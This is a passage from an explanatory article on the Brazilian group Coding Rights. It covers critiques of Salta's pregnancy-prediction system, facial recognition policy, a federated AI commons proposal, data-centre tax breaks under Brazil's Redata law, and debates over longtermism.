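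The ministry's technology coordinator, Pablo Abeleira, put the model's accuracy at close to 90% in a pilot. Urtubey's "86 per cent" suggested a girl's risk of pregnancy, which this kind of accuracy does not measure. Eticas Foundation also reports a false positive rate of 15%. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 girls will become pregnant and the model flags 86 of them. If it also flags 15% of the other 900, or 135 girls, fewer than four in ten of those flagged would become pregnant.

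Even the reported accuracy was probably inflated. In July 2018, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires' Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a criticism of the method, which a Microsoft engineer had posted online. They found that the developers had tested the model on data also used to train it.

For example, a flexible model trained on data about ten girls, two of whom have been pregnant, can learn that the two are "15, no hot water, six people at home" and "17, hot water, four people at home". Tested on the same ten girls, it scores ten out of ten because it has memorised the answers. Suppose it is then tested on ten new girls. Two become pregnant but match neither description, and a third matches one but does not become pregnant. The model gets these three wrong and scores seven, while a program that always answered "no" would score eight.

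The researchers had other objections that a proper test would not resolve. The survey recorded past and current pregnancies, but the ministry wanted to predict future ones. Some of the recorded facts may have resulted from a pregnancy, since a baby makes a household larger. The answers were also unreliable. Luciana Ferrer, one of the researchers, pointed out that many girls would hide a pregnancy, especially if they had had an abortion or wanted one. Abortion was then illegal in most cases, and better-off families had easier access to a safe one. A model trained on such answers partly learns which girls report a pregnancy, and may then wrongly treat poverty as a cause of pregnancy.

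Balmaceda and colleagues go further and call the promised prediction technically impossible. This is too strong if they mean that nobody can estimate a group's risk. Researchers who followed girls for several years could estimate it, though not with the certainty that Urtubey claimed.

The system's defenders presented it as a way to find girls who needed help before it was too late. Officials also maintained that people gave their data voluntarily and that storing it on a server abroad was legal. The ministry never specified what would follow a high score, and it did not publish the technical report and evidence of impact that the World Wide Web Foundation asked for. Early help is a reasonable aim, and offering it by mistake might do a girl little harm. But without a plan for helping the girls, the most certain result was a government list of poor girls whom officials expected to become pregnant.

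In *Decolonising AI* (2019), an article for the yearbook *Global Information Society Watch*, Peña and Varon also argued that the promise of predicting pregnancies gave opponents of abortion an excuse to call legalisation unnecessary. Several people around the project did oppose abortion. The founder of one partner, the CONIN foundation, campaigned against abortion and condoms, and the minister responsible said his ministry defended children "from their conception". This is good evidence of the beliefs behind the project but weaker evidence of its purpose, because the province's agreement with Microsoft dates from 2017, before the debate in Congress. Hagerty and colleagues credit Peña and Varon's analysis with bringing the system to the attention of English-speaking readers, one of the clearest signs of influence in this part of their work.

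A new provincial government, not the critics, ended the system after the 2019 elections, along with other Urtubey programmes. FIRN reports that the system is in use in three other Argentine provinces and in La Guajira, Colombia, but Eticas Foundation describes those governments as still negotiating. Argentina legalised abortion up to the 14th week in December 2020.

### Chile and Brazil

Microsoft took the idea to Brazil in September 2019 as Projeto Horus. It signed a six-month agreement with the Ministry of Citizenship to test AI on Criança Feliz, a federal programme for young children, starting in the city of Campina Grande. Varon and Peña filed freedom of information requests for the results. The ministry replied that it had no information on the margin of error and that the programme was not using the technology. Microsoft cancelled an interview after receiving their questions. FIRN calls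 the project "digital colonialism", but it remains unclear from the report whether Microsoft ever received the data of poor Brazilians.

The other case, Chile's Sistema Alerta Niñez (Childhood Alert System), was built more carefully. Universities in Chile and New Zealand designed it to estimate which children were at risk of having their rights violated, so that local offices could reach them first. The government stressed that its score was only one source of information and that people made the final decision. Varon and Peña doubted that busy staff would overrule the score, though they had no field study to support this.

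Their best evidence is from the developers' own report. In it, the developers recommended starting with newborns, partly because families are then "open to accepting additional support", and saw no concerns about race in Chile like those elsewhere. Children's rights groups had already warned of discrimination against Indigenous and migrant families. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit of possible bias, but the government refused to release the results.

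### Facial recognition and the AI bill

Coding Rights' work on facial recognition began with access to public services. To confirm a person's identity, a program compares a new photograph with the one on file and accepts the match if they are similar enough. A trans person's face may have changed since the one on file was taken, and the name or gender on record may be wrong. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown in 2018 that commercial programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

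In 2021 Mariah Rafaela Silva and Varon asked whether Brazilian public bodies were checking for such failures. According to FIRN's summary, the authorities released little information about accuracy, none of it broken down by group. An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If 1% of users are trans, and a program wrongly rejects 20% of them but only 1% of everyone else, it wrongly rejects about 1.2% of all users. Silva and Varon showed that the authorities were not tracking whom they excluded, but did not measure how many trans people lost access to a service.

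Nobody can opt out of facial recognition cameras in the street, which compare every passer-by with a list of wanted people. In June 2022 more than 50 Brazilian legislators filed bills to ban facial recognition in public spaces, as part of Sai da Minha Cara ("Get Out of My Face"), an effort by Coding Rights and other groups. Police forces kept buying the technology. In 2025 researchers at CESeC, a public security research centre in Rio, and federal public defenders counted more than 370 active projects, in areas with about 80 million inhabitants.

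Coding Rights also made a submission to the commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022 to draft a law on AI. The commission's draft became bill 2338 of 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. That version sets stricter duties for high-risk systems and bans live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions for finding missing people, catching offenders in the act and carrying out arrest warrants. Police use facial recognition cameras mostly to find people with warrants against them, so the ban would leave much of the current practice in place.

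The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee began considering it in 2025. Dozens of organisations had sent the commission their views, and many wanted limits on facial recognition, so nobody can credit a particular clause to Coding Rights.

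## AI ownership, data centres and feminist alternatives, 2024 to 2026

Brazil's AI bill, like Not My A.I., mostly concerns what a system may do to the people it scores or watches. From 2024, as the technology changed, Coding Rights gave more attention to who owns AI and what it consumes. A program like the one in Salta can run on an ordinary office computer, but the large language models behind chatbots need data centres, and only a few companies can afford the biggest ones.

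It also followed from older work on the internet's physical side. In *Technological Cartographies*, Varon objected to the image of a "cloud" because it makes people forget the cables, servers, minerals and toxic waste that the internet depends on. In 2020, she and Camila Nobrega had already accused technology companies of selling AI as a cure for climate change while making the problem worse.

### A federated AI commons

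In 2024, when Brazil held the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, Varon wrote a policy brief with the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Fostering a Federated AI Commons ecosystem* asked G20 governments to support an alternative to AI built by a handful of companies. The three submitted it to the T20, the think tanks that advise the G20.

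A commons is a resource that its users govern together. "Federated" here describes an organisation in which many small groups keep control of their own data and models and cooperate on the rest. The brief covers five things:

| Part | Proposal | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Only data that people have agreed to share | Data cooperatives and public trusts |
| Models | Small models, each for one task | Communities, working with developers |
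| Labelling and moderation | Decently paid work | Workers' cooperatives |
| Companies built with public money | Public shareholding, preferably a majority | The public, with a say in governance |
| Computing power | Shared infrastructure | Left open |

Governments would pay for most of this, though the brief does not include a budget. They would favour cooperatives and small local firms when buying software, and fund research on shared infrastructure and training for researchers outside rich countries. The brief also calls for fines on large companies in proportion to their revenue, a ban on public money for military AI, and a rule requiring companies to prove a product harmless before releasing it.

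The best evidence for small models comes from translation. Meta had announced one model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. In 2023, Hadgu and colleagues found that two small organisations, Lesan and Ghana NLP, had better data and models than Meta for Amharic, Tigrinya and two dialects of Twi. But Gebru and people from both organisations carried out the comparison, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since. Varon and colleagues add that Meta's publicity scared off investors, who assumed Meta had made the small firms obsolete.

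Whether such groups could afford the computing depends on what they want to build. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word piece in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion word pieces needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One high-end chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in three and a half days and cost about $200 to rent at $2.50 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations, around the scale of the leading companies' models, would take the same chip almost 8,000 years and cost some $170 million at that rate.

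So a community can afford a small model, although salaries, failed attempts and collecting data will cost far more than the chip. It cannot afford to compete with the leading companies, but the brief doesn't propose that. IT for Change's *Governing Computational Infrastructure for Strong and Just AI Economies*, another brief for the G20, describes the same shortage of computing power in universities and poorer countries, and proposes common guidelines for opening up access.

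Demand is the harder problem. The strongest models of 2026 come from a few American companies, and the best downloadable ones, mostly Chinese, are some months behind. A small model has to beat these, which people can often use for free. It has the best chance where the companies have little data or little reason to care, as with Tigrinya. A federation could also adapt a downloadable model, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch, but it would then depend on whoever released that model.

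Public control also brings risks. A provincial ministry ran the system in Salta, so a public majority on the board would have put the same officials in charge. Varon and colleagues want publicly funded research to be free for all to use, which is in some tension with their demand to stop large companies from taking communities' datasets without consent or payment. An ordinary open licence would let those companies use the datasets, so communities would need licences with conditions and the means to enforce them.

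The brief drew on an earlier Coding Rights survey of potential participants. The survey found 247 groups in Africa, Europe and the Americas, which shows interest but not that they could run a shared system. The G20 cannot pass laws, and its leaders' declaration that November created no programme of this kind.

A smaller attempt to fund alternatives began in 2025. According to its annual report for that year, Coding Rights joined the operating committee of IA Feminista, a project of the Feminist Artificial Intelligence Research Network in Latin America and the Caribbean. Late that year, the project invited concept notes for AI to address issues such as gender-based violence, reproductive rights and labour rights. These notes are only outlines, so they don't show whether the tools will work.

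### TRAMAS and digital farming

While the G20 brief was about ownership, TRAMAS looked at what the technology industry does to the places that supply it. The project's four case studies come from a coalition of feminist groups and researchers in Chile, Brazil and Mexico. Coding Rights' *Launch of the TRAMAS platform* describes interviews with people defending their land and water in each place. Together the cases cover the industry from the mine to the user:

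| Stage | Place | Researchers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Penco, Chile | Paz Peña, Cecilia Ananías | Residents' resistance to a rare earth mine |
| Manufacturing | El Salto, Mexico | Jes Ciacci, Sofía Enciso | Pollution in a district with 675 companies |
| Data centres | Querétaro, Mexico | Paola Ricaurte Quijano, Teresa Roldán Soria | Water, land and official secrecy |
| Use | MATOPIBA, Brazil | Mariana Tamari, Joana Varon | Digital farming and land conflicts |

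The case studies show conflicts, but they don't show what share of the damage comes from AI. Much of the demand for rare earths comes from electric cars and wind turbines, and factories have polluted El Salto since the 19th century. The digital industry adds to both problems.

MATOPIBA, named after the first letters of the states of Maranhão, Tocantins, Piauí and Bahia, is the main area where Brazilian agribusiness is expanding, largely into the Cerrado, a savanna. Varon did fieldwork at Agrishow, a yearly farm technology fair in Ribeirão Preto, to learn what future the industry was promoting. She and Tamari then interviewed the specialists Karina Kato, Larissa Packer and Vinicius Gomes de Aguiar. They also worked with Antonia Laudeci Oliveira Moraes on a case study of Gleba Tauá, a community in Tocantins whose families have lived there for nearly a century.

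Their main finding concerns the Rural Environmental Registry, known as CAR, in which landholders declare the boundaries of their own properties. Someone who wants public or communal land draws it on the digital map as their own. The state is slow to check such claims, and neither satellites nor automatic checks can tell an old community from a recent invader. Tamari (2026), in *Between the algorithmisation of territories and the monoculture of data*, calls the result "digital land grabbing". The claimant can use the entry to make their hold on the land look legitimate, and the overlapping claims hide the people already there.

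An entry in CAR is not a legal title to land, and the damage comes from banks, buyers and officials who treat it as one. The registry also has a procedure for traditional communities to enter their land collectively, and satellite images are Brazil's main means of detecting illegal deforestation. The state's practice of accepting claims years before checking them is therefore a bigger problem than digital records themselves.

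The second finding is that drones have circled small farms and sprayed pesticide over homes, gardens and water sources. Manufacturers promote the same machines as a precise way to use fewer chemicals. Both can be true, because an operator can also use that precision to target a neighbour.

Tamari was no longer co-director of Coding Rights when she published this account in April 2026. She gives no count of false registrations or drone attacks, and one community and three interviews can show how the dispossession works but not how common it is. AI also plays a smaller part than the title suggests, since people could do most of this harm without it, using a self-declared map and a remote-controlled sprayer.

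### Brazil's data centres

The case study on Querétaro soon became directly useful in Brazil. In September 2025 the government issued Provisional Measure 1318/25, which created Redata, a set of tax breaks for companies that build data centres. A provisional measure takes effect at once but lapses if Congress doesn't approve it in time. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Communications was consulting the public on a wider national policy for data centres. Coding Rights and Peña's organisation, the Instituto Latinoamericano de Terraformación, responded to the consultation on 29 September.

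The government argued that Brazil has too few data centres because it taxes the equipment too heavily. According to Brasscom, Brazil's technology trade association, building a data centre in Brazil costs 20 to 30% more than the world average, and Latin America has 2% of the world's capacity. Servers make up 62% of the cost of a typical centre, so a tax on them matters more than the price of land, for example. A general tax reform was already going to remove much of this tax burden. Ministério das Comunicações (2025) presented Redata as a way to bring those benefits forward to 2026 and make the country a strategic centre for the industry. Officials also said that about 60% of Brazil's data processing took place abroad. Fernando Haddad, then finance minister, spoke of 2 trillion reais of investment over ten years, a figure that depends on how many companies come.

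Coding Rights' *Contribuição para Tomada de Subsídios do Ministério das Comunicações* (2025) first disputes the promise of jobs. In Querétaro, officials said each Microsoft data centre would create 100 direct jobs, but only 17 were on record at two centres, Ascenty 1 and Ascenty 2. Coding Rights called this a shortfall of 83%, but the correct figure is 91.5%, because two centres at 100 jobs each would have created 200. The comparison also applies a promise about Microsoft's centres to centres named after another company. The general point is still sound, because a finished data centre needs few staff and specialised firms often bring their own builders from one project to the next.

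Coding Rights mostly asked the government for figures on water and energy, including how much each project would use and how it would affect prices. A rough calculation suggests that energy is the bigger worry. A centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, as much as about 400,000 Brazilian homes. The provisional measure limited direct water use to 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour for companies that wanted the tax break. For the same centre, that is 120,000 litres a day, about what 800 people use at home. At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common estimate for data centres in general, it would use 4.3 million litres a day. Coding Rights' warning that water use could be "catastrophic" therefore applies better to centres outside the scheme, or to those within it if the limit is not enforced.

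The submission also cites Han and colleagues' estimate that air pollution linked to data centres can burden some communities 200 times as heavily as others. That estimate comes from a model of the United States, where power stations burn far more coal and gas than in Brazil. Brazil gets almost nine-tenths of its electricity from renewable sources, so the effect there should be smaller unless new data centres lead to new gas plants.

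Both sides appealed to sovereignty. The government wanted Brazilian data to stay in Brazil. Coding Rights replied that a data centre in Brazil doesn't give the country control if an American company owns it, and cited Snowden's evidence of spying on the Brazilian government and Brazilian companies. A 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, supports this argument because it lets US authorities order companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data wherever they store it. Local data centres do shorten delays for users and create some business for Brazilian suppliers, but these benefits don't give Brazil control over the data.

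As an alternative, Coding Rights proposed investment in public universities, free software, and training in cybersecurity and computer engineering. Government data would go to centres run by the government or by national companies. Coding Rights also wanted a federal classification of data centres by environmental impact, so that companies couldn't move to the state with the weakest rules. The submission doesn't estimate what the public alternative would cost. Universities would still have to buy most of their chips from abroad, though they would decide for themselves what to run on them.

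The request for independent studies before any decision was the easiest to defend. Two months later Cetic.br (2025), a research centre on internet use in Brazil, published a first attempt to count and locate the country's data centres. The government had therefore offered the tax breaks before anyone had a reliable list of them.

Congress never voted on the provisional measure, which lapsed in early 2026. José Guimarães, the government's leader in the lower house, put its content into an ordinary bill, which the house passed in February. Senado Notícias' *Incentivo para instalação de data centers no Brasil é aprovado pelo Senado* (2026) reports that the Senate approved the bill on 1 September under an urgent procedure, without sending it to committees. The rapporteur, Cid Gomes, changed only the wording, because any change of substance would have sent the bill back to the lower house. Queiroz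 (2026), in *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito e projeto vai à sanção*, describes the bill as one of the government's main measures to attract investment as AI drives up demand for computing.

The bill became Law 15.504 on 16 September 2026. It exempts companies from import duty and several other federal taxes on equipment for five years. In return, they must use renewable or low-emission energy and, according to Correio do Povo's *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais*, reserve part of their capacity for the Brazilian market. Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026) gives an official estimate of 5.2 billion reais in lost revenue in 2026 and 1 billion in each of the next two years. The sharp fall fits the government's description of Redata as an advance on the tax reform.

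Most of that 5.2 billion will probably not be spent in 2026. The ministries could not agree on which energy sources should qualify, especially natural gas, and the detailed rules were still unpublished on 24 November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026). Coding Rights lost the argument over whether to have tax breaks, but disagreement over energy, an issue it had raised, was still delaying the scheme two months after the law passed. Nothing suggests that its submission caused the ministries' dispute.

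Coding Rights also took the argument to COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. With five other organisations, it signed a declaration that the rapid growth of AI endangers emissions cuts and the move to clean energy. Meira (2026), in *Hacia una transición digital justa frente a la crisis climática*, writes for Derechos Digitales that the conference instead strengthened the belief that innovation will solve the climate crisis. AI can save energy in some uses, such as balancing a power grid, so its overall effect depends on whether these savings outgrow the demand from data centres.

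### Cards, compost and science fiction

Coding Rights has used games and fiction, among other methods, to explore what could be built instead of the data centres that campaigners oppose. It worked with Costanza-Chock to design the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, a deck of cards that helps groups invent technologies for a future they want. The cards represent values, everyday objects, people and places, and situations. In 2025, Coding Rights used the deck in a workshop for passers-by in a São Paulo underground station.

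In an invented round, the players draw the values "consent" and "solidarity", an umbrella, a woman who commutes by underground, and a situation in which the police have put facial recognition cameras in the stations. One player suggests an umbrella that hides her face. Another objects that it fails on solidarity because it protects only its owner and makes her look suspicious. They then try an umbrella that lights up whenever a camera scans its owner and adds the camera to a public map, so that all passengers can learn where the police are watching them. But nobody has asked the passengers for consent, so the group adds a rule that a station must offer an entrance without cameras.

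The umbrella could not work as described, because a camera gives off no signal when software compares a face with a police list. But the players now have reasons to demand a public register of cameras and an entrance without cameras, both of which a city council could provide. Such a game can produce demands like these and give people whom engineers seldom consult the confidence to discuss technology. It cannot show whether a design is safe, what it would cost or whether anyone would use it. The players also choose from values preselected for the deck, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public wants.

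In their manifesto *Compost Engineers and Sus Saberes Lentos* ("Compost Engineers and Their Slow Knowledge"), Varon and the Chilean artist and researcher Lucía Egaña Rojas question the term "artificial intelligence" itself. They argue that it treats speed, efficiency and calculation as the whole of intelligence, and leaves out intuition, cooperation and the ability to repair.

The compost engineers are the people, fungi, bacteria, insects and plants that turn waste into soil. Varon and Egaña Rojas propose a prototype, a wild garden with compost, stored rainwater, solar panels, microscopes and sensors. They would "train" the garden with older techniques from fields such as cooking, textiles and healing, in place of the data a company uses to train a model. Their most concrete example is using mushroom material to absorb copper, zinc and other metals from polluted ground.

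Compost cannot replace a language model for jobs such as translating Tigrinya, and calling soil intelligent stretches the word until it covers almost any complex system. The manifesto is more useful for deciding what to fund, as a test of whether a technology restores anything it uses up. It also includes a caution against its own romanticism from Daniela Torres, a biotechnologist at the Fungi Foundation, who told Varon and Egaña Rojas that competition and collaboration happen in nature at the same time.

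They also coordinated *Una Bolsa de Semillas* ("A Bag of Seeds"), a book of 11 feminist science fiction stories from Abya Yala, an Indigenous name for the Americas. The contributors answered an open call and met online eight times in October 2024. The title recalls an essay by the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who suggested that the first great human tool was a bag for gathering food, not a weapon. The book has often been among the best sellers at one Chilean bookshop. Its readership is small, with a first print run of 800 copies and a second of 300, but fiction can reach people who don't read policy briefs.

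### Whose future?

The stories are meant to compete with those of Silicon Valley. In her 2025 essay *Bilhões de motivos* ("Billions of Reasons"), Varon argues that the ideologies of its "techno-oligarchies", and their visions of the future, are converging with Donald Trump's government. She calls on campaigners to confront the story that the "tech bros" tell. That year Coding Rights also released the first episode of the podcast *IMAGINE*, in which Gebru and the philosopher Annette Zimmermann discussed two of these ideologies. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Effective accelerationism is the view that humanity should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as it can.

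In the G20 brief, Varon and colleagues argue that companies talk about AI destroying humanity in the far future to distract the public from the harm their products already do, and then present themselves as the ones who can save us.

Part of the political claim is easy to support. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, and two years earlier he had called a book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". But this doesn't show that longtermism led him to support Trump. Longtermism and accelerationism also imply opposite policies on AI. Many longtermists want governments to slow its development until it is safe, and accelerationists regard them as opponents.

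William MacAskill, the Scottish philosopher whose book Musk praised, argues that caring about future people is no different in principle from caring about people far away. He also warns against any group fixing its values for all time, which is close to Varon's fear of a future designed by a few men. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the accelerationist reply in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI could prevent deaths from disease and accidents. His argument depends on the benefits reaching the people who need them, and Varon's work on ownership is mostly about why they may not.

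Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. This suggests that the public can worry about both, but it does not show whether talk of catastrophe draws money and officials' attention away from cases like Salta.
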